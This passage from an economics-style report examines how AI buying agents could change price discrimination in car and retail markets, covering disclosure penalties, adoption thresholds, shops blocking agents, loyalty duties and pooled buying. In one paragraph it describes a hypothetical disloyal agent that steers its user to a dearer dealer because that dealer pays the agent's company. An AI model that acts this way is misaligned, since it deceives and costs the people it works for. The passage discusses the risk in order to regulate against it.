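An agent that writes to a dealer can hide its user's race and gender, but if the dealer knows it is an AI, the user may pay for that instead. Suppose a buyer would normally get $2,000 of a $4,000 surplus, and an AI label costs 18% of this, or $360. The first column of figures below comes from the final offers in the Chicago audit:

| | Extra paid when bargaining in person | Extra paid through an anonymous agent known to be AI |
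|---|---|---|
| White men | $0 | $360 |
| White women | $92 | $360 |
| Black women | $411 | $360 |
| Black men | $1,101 | $360 |

This combines a points game with car prices from decades earlier, so it shows only how the trade-off works. The group gaps disappear because everyone pays the same penalty. Black men save $741, Black women save very little, and white buyers pay more than before. The difference goes to the dealers, which widens the side gap. (An agent that bargains better than its user could easily recover $360, and the table leaves this out.)

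White buyers would then have a reason to haggle in person. If most of the remaining agent users were Black, dealers could treat agent use as a sign of race, much as a pricing program can do with a postcode. Agents therefore hide a trait best when people from all groups use them.

Real dealers might not penalise AI users. Autobytel's dealers gave good prices to customers they had not seen, perhaps because using the website suggested that a customer was well informed. A dealer may similarly assume that a buyer with an AI agent has collected quotes from every dealer in town, whereas the labels in the points game gave no information about a player's outside options.

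The outcome depends heavily on what an agent has to disclose, and when. If it must identify itself as AI in its first message, the dealer can take that into account in the opening price, which is where the penalty began in the points game. If it only has to do so before the deal becomes binding, the dealer quotes without knowing, but could still back out or raise the price. The rule would therefore work better if the dealer could not raise the quote after learning that the buyer was using AI.

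A disclosure rule that applied only to businesses would spare consumers' agents the penalty. But customers would learn that they face an AI, which may lead some to bargain less well. Requiring an agent to say that it represents a person would probably do little to improve the offers it receives, judging by both experiments on human beneficiaries.

Rules about disclosing the user's identity matter as much as rules about the AI. If a dealer can demand a name before quoting a price, a Black buyer who uses an agent may be penalized both for being Black and for using AI. Buyers would be better protected if the agent could prove it has the money and authority to buy, and withhold the buyer's name until the price is fixed.

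None of these experiments varied when AI use was disclosed. They also didn't test whether the penalty for using AI depends on the user's race or gender, or whether a dealer's software would treat another AI worse, as people did. An audit could test much of this by sending dealers the same written offers under different names or no name, and stating in half of them that an AI is bargaining for the buyer. The most useful comparison would be between a Black buyer who writes under their own name and an anonymous buyer whose agent discloses that it is an AI.

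## What happens to prices when most buyers have an agent

Sellers have little reason to change their prices if only one buyer in a hundred has an AI agent, and the agent affects only its user. If most buyers have one, sellers may have to lower their prices for everybody, including people who bargain for themselves. But those people could instead become the only customers sellers can still overcharge. The outcome depends on how many people have agents, whether sellers can treat the rest differently, and whether shops allow agents.

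### Cheaper searching, and what could cancel the gains

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi and colleagues, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that using a market is costly. A buyer has to find sellers, learn their prices, negotiate, agree on a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Most of these costs are human time, and an agent could do much of the work for almost nothing.

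They expect agents to do more for consumers than make comparison easier. Agents should be less influenced than people by advertising and by page layouts designed to nudge buyers. They should also avoid mistakes that some firms profit from, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much the customer calls. As demand moves towards better value, producers would have more reason to improve their products and less reason to spend on persuasion.

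Some people will use an agent only to save effort, even if the deal is no better or slightly worse. A busy parent may pay $50 more for a car to avoid three evenings of haggling. Agents could therefore benefit their users without narrowing any price gap.

Shahidi and colleagues also list frictions that could cancel some of the gains, including congestion. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, people apply for many more jobs, and employers struggle to identify the right candidates. The same could happen to requests for quotes. Suppose a market has 50 car dealers, and each buyer contacts three of them before buying a car. The dealers answer three requests per sale. If each buyer's agent contacts all 50 instead, the dealers answer 50 requests per sale. At $5 of staff time per answer, the cost of answering requests rises from $15 to $250 per sale.

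Dealers would also learn less about a buyer from each request. About 13% of Autobytel's requests led to a sale, but if every buyer contacts 50 dealers, at most 2% of requests can. Dealers might then ignore agents or reply with a poor standard offer. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond to floods of messages by charging for each one or requiring proof of identity. A dealer could ask for a deposit before quoting, which would filter out idle requests but also exclude buyers who are short of cash.

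Another friction is obfuscation, in which sellers make prices hard to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences by making comparison easy, but it largely failed to, partly because sellers found ways to hide the full price. A dealer might advertise a car for $20,500 and add $900 in fees at signing, while a rival advertises the same car for $21,000 with all fees included. An agent that ranks dealers by advertised price would choose the first, whose car costs $400 more. It could avoid this mistake by demanding the total in writing, so the effect of obfuscation depends on how carefully the agent checks prices.

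Prices can also rise because better search helps buyers find products that suit them better, and they will pay more for those products. This may be part of why house prices rose in Jinan after estate agents got an AI copilot. Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question.

### How many buyers need an agent

A simple model shows when agents would help people who don't have them. Suppose a product costs a seller $100. Buyers with agents know they can get it elsewhere for $110 and refuse to pay more. Buyers without agents don't know this and would pay up to $140. If the seller posts one price for everyone, $110 earns $10 from each buyer, while $140 earns $40 but only from buyers without agents. With a share a of buyers using agents, the low price is more profitable when

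10 > 40(1 − a), which means a > 75%

Below 75%, people without agents pay $140. Above it, they pay $110, although nothing about them has changed.

The threshold depends on how much the seller can overcharge:

threshold = 1 − (low price − cost) / (high price − cost)

The threshold is 50% if people without agents would pay only $120, and 90% if they would pay $200. So the more sellers can exploit people without agents, the larger the share of buyers who must have agents before those people are safe.

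Competition lowers prices sooner. The economists Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz published a model in 1977 in which some shoppers know every store's price and others pick a store at random. Suppose, similarly, that agents send their users to the cheapest of five sellers, while other buyers choose at random. The first seller to charge $110 attracts every agent user, but each seller that follows has to share them. If a is the share of buyers with agents and we count buyers in units of one-fifth of the market, a seller earns 10 × [(1 − a) + 5a/k] when k sellers charge the low price, and 40 × (1 − a) if it charges the high one. The first seller cuts its price once 37.5% of buyers have agents, and the last only above 75%.

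| Buyers with agents | Sellers charging $110 | Average price paid without an agent | The same, if sellers quote each buyer separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | $140 | $140 |
| 60% | 2 of 5 | $128 | $140 |
| 70% | 3 of 5 | $122 | $140 |
| 80% | All 5 | $110 | $140 |

In the last column, a seller can quote $110 to buyers with agents and $140 to everyone else. The agents then protect only their own users, however many buyers have one. Markets where buyers haggle work this way by default, because each buyer gets a separate quote.

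A public price can also close the price gap between richer and poorer buyers before everyone has an agent. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and a single seller cuts its posted price from $140 to $110 once more than 75% of buyers have agents. If 90% of richer buyers and 40% of poorer buyers have them, overall adoption is 65%, so the posted price stays at $140. Agent users buy elsewhere for $110, so richer buyers pay $113 on average and poorer buyers pay $128. If adoption rises to 95% and 60%, the overall share passes 75%, the posted price falls to $110 and the $15 gap disappears. If the seller instead quoted each buyer a separate price, a gap of $10.50 would remain.

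The public price has to be what people pay. A seller who posts $140 but privately gives agents $30 off is in effect quoting them a separate price. Sellers could also post different prices in different neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood would then have to reach the threshold by itself, and poorer ones would reach it last.

The model leaves out what agents cost. Once everyone pays $110, a buyer has no reason to pay for an agent, and if enough people cancel their subscriptions, the price goes back up. Adoption would stay above the threshold only if agents were free or people wanted them for other reasons.

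It also leaves out sellers' fixed costs. Ayres and Siegelman suggested that some car dealers rely on a few very profitable sales. Suppose a dealer makes $100,000 on 100 cars, $50,000 of it from ten buyers, and needs the full $100,000 to stay in business. The other 90 buyers contribute about $556 each. If agents get all 100 buyers the same price, each has to contribute $1,000, so the 90 who used to bargain well pay about $444 more.

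Finally, the model takes the $110 offer as given. Sellers' software might push it up, since the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in simulations that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Some agents would also miss the offer, so having an agent would not always protect the buyer.

### Who has an agent now

Adoption is far below any of these thresholds. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that it can negotiate for its users, for instance to sell a car for more or lower a bill, but gives no figures for how well it does. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, as Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, reports. More than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and their average purchase was over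 $200. That is roughly 3% of adults in the two countries with the agent and 1% shopping with it. (About 3% of car buyers used Autobytel in 1999.)

Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, expects the free version to be enough for the vast majority of users. The paid versions have higher usage limits, which could let an agent contact more sellers or keep negotiating longer.

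OpenAI offers its agents, called Dots, only to subscribers. It launched them for its more expensive plans in September and opened them to people paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). The more expensive plans cost $100 and $200 a month in April, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026).

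Free ChatGPT users also get a weaker model. In August 2026, the trade site Arabian Reseller reported that ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, and that free users got GPT-5.6 Luna by default while Plus and Pro subscribers got the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model gap like the one in Project Deal could therefore depend on income. A $100-a-month plan costs $1,200 a year, which is 3% of a $40,000 income and 0.6% of a $200,000 one.

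For an occasional large purchase, though, the price of a subscription may not be a serious barrier. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a buyer facing a strong seller gained 2.7% of the surplus by upgrading to the stronger model. If a car sale had a surplus of $4,000, that gain would be $108, which is more than the $20 price of a one-month subscription but less than half the $240 price of a full year. People who know this could subscribe for just the month when they buy a car.

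Surveys of chatbot use suggest who might adopt agents first. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30 and 10% of those aged 65 or over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of people with a high-school education or less. Education is only a rough guide to income, and these figures predate both Muse and Dots. But older women paid the most in the car sales that Chandra and colleagues studied, so if agents spread in the same order, some of the people who most need them would get them last.

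The gender gap in ChatGPT use seems to have closed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified users by first name and found that about 80% had typically masculine names in the first months after the launch in late 2022, but only 48% did by June 2025. These figures don't measure how much people use ChatGPT or which plan they have, so they don't show that women and men have equally good AI negotiators.

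### Shops that block, charge or steer agents

An agent can improve its user's outside option only if it can find out what other sellers charge. A large shop that shuts agents out makes this harder, even if the shop never haggles. Amazon has tried to shut agents out in court and with technical blocks.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to add a tag that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but stays during the appeal kept it from taking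 effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, 2026).

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that "whoever" means a person. It reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user accessed the store, because the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". In September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

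But the ruling depends on how Comet works, and it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Muse uses its own browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, so the court's reasoning may not protect Meta. If an agent's visit to a store counts as the user's visit, the user may also be the one breaking the store's rules. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

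Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon changed its approach on September 21. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, and told users of Meta's agent, Muse, that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The article suggests a commercial motive as well, since Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025 and an agent can skip the advertisements.

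Walmart, Best Buy and the e-commerce company Shopify, by contrast, have agreed to work with Muse. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on November 17 that Amazon might readmit outside agents, according to IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), a Chinese news report.

A shop could also admit agents but require them to identify themselves, as Amazon's terms do. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, explains that an agent has to include a line of text in each request it sends. This helps a shop stop fraud, but it also lets the shop quote one price to agents and another to people. A rule that agents must identify themselves would therefore be safer if shops also had to offer agents and people the same price.

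Websites could also charge agents for access. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, lets them charge automated visitors for each page. Shahidi and colleagues see a case for this, since agents could generate enormous traffic that websites have to pay for. At ten cents a page, comparing 50 sellers would cost $5. That is trivial when buying a car, but it would make comparison pointless for a $12 toy. People who mostly make small purchases would lose more of the benefit of comparing sellers.

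A shop can favour its own agent without excluding others completely, by making them less convenient to use. Jassy expects Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to be the main agent in its store. More than 400 million customers used it in a year, and Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, reports that the assistant's American users spend 50% more per order than other customers. This could be because keen shoppers are more likely to use it, because it helps people find what they want, or because it steers them towards more expensive products.

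### Equal agents, loyal agents, mediators and pools

One proposal is to give everyone an agent that meets a common standard. This would remove differences between users' AI models, but prices in the Camry market varied widely even though everyone had the same AI model. A useful standard would also have to cover the interview, the price data and the bargaining strategy. It would have to rise over time, because a buyer agent that was good enough last year may lose to this year's seller agents. A better test would measure how much of the surplus a buyer agent wins against current seller agents.

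A law could require companies that run agents to put their users' interests before their own, as lawyers must with their clients. This duty of loyalty would address agents that steer users toward sellers who pay the agent's company. Suppose two dealers offer the same car for $21,000 and $21,300, and the second pays the agent's company $200 per sale. A disloyal agent recommends the second, and its user pays $300 more. A regulator could detect this by repeating the request with the payment switched to the other dealer and checking whether the recommendation changes.

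People who don't pay may be the most exposed. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (Willison, 2026) notes that in January 2026, OpenAI planned to test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and its $8 plan, but not in the more expensive ones. Advertisements beside an answer need not change the answer, but they give the company a reason to please sellers. Muse has no advertisements, though Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. A duty of loyalty could therefore narrow the gap between free and paying users.

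A loyalty duty could also remove the commissions that keep agents free to use. If a company replaced its commissions with a subscription, fewer people would have an agent, and adoption might never reach the level that protects people without one. Autobytel showed that payments from sellers don't always ruin a service, but its dealers paid a monthly fee, which gave it less reason to favour high prices than a percentage commission would. Requiring companies to disclose commissions and ignore them when ranking offers might preserve free agents, but nobody has tested whether a loyalty duty narrows price gaps.

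Loyal agents can still leave both sides worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe the choice of an agent as a game and propose that neutral mediators, such as the platforms where agents meet, set its rules. In their example, two parties negotiate a contract, and each can use an expensive or a cheap model. The second party can also use a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards that party. These are the payoffs after costs:

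| Models and tool | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both expensive, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap, without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

If each party chooses what is best for itself, they end up in the first row, although both would do better in the second. If a mediator bans the tool, they end up in the third row, where the total gain is highest. But the first party gets the whole gain, so a split that was equal becomes unequal. The banned tool supplies the same kind of information that helped the hospitals with the worst prices. A mediator who maximises total gains could therefore take away a tool the weaker side relies on.

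Mediators can aim for equality instead. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, one party has a powerful model and prefers to negotiate in free-form language, while the other has a limited model and prefers a rigid format. Each party gets 5 if both use its preferred format and 3 if both use the other's, but each loses 2 if they choose different formats. A mediator who tosses a coin and tells both which format to use gives each an average of 4, and neither gains by disobeying. The payoffs in all these examples are assumptions, so the examples show only what mediation could do.

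The obvious mediator for prices would learn both reservation prices in confidence and split the surplus equally. This would remove the effect of differences in bargaining skill but not in outside options, so a buyer with a higher reservation price would still pay more. Both sides also have a reason to lie. If the dealer's minimum is $20,000, a buyer who would pay $22,000 could claim a maximum of $21,000 and pay $20,500 instead of $21,000. If the dealer also overstates its minimum, they may miss a deal that would have benefited both.

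Pooled buying doesn't require knowing anyone's reservation price. Suppose 100 buyers ask the seller in the threshold model for one price for all of them. Sixty would pay up to $110, and 40 would pay up to $140. If the seller quoted each buyer separately, it would earn 60 × $10 + 40 × $40 = $2,200. If the pool will buy only at $110, the seller earns $1,000 or nothing. If the seller accepts, the 40 buyers who would have paid $140 pay $110 like the rest, so a pool can create a single price in a market that doesn't have one.

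The closest evidence is from Autobytel, because dealers who treated its customers badly risked losing its future customers. A buying pool's size alone may help less, since the hospitals that bought the most stents paid only 7% less than those that bought the fewest. A pool also needs a rival seller to turn to and members who want similar things, which is easier for a common new car than for a house. Dealers might try to recover the lost profit from people outside the pool, so it matters that anyone can join, even without an agent.
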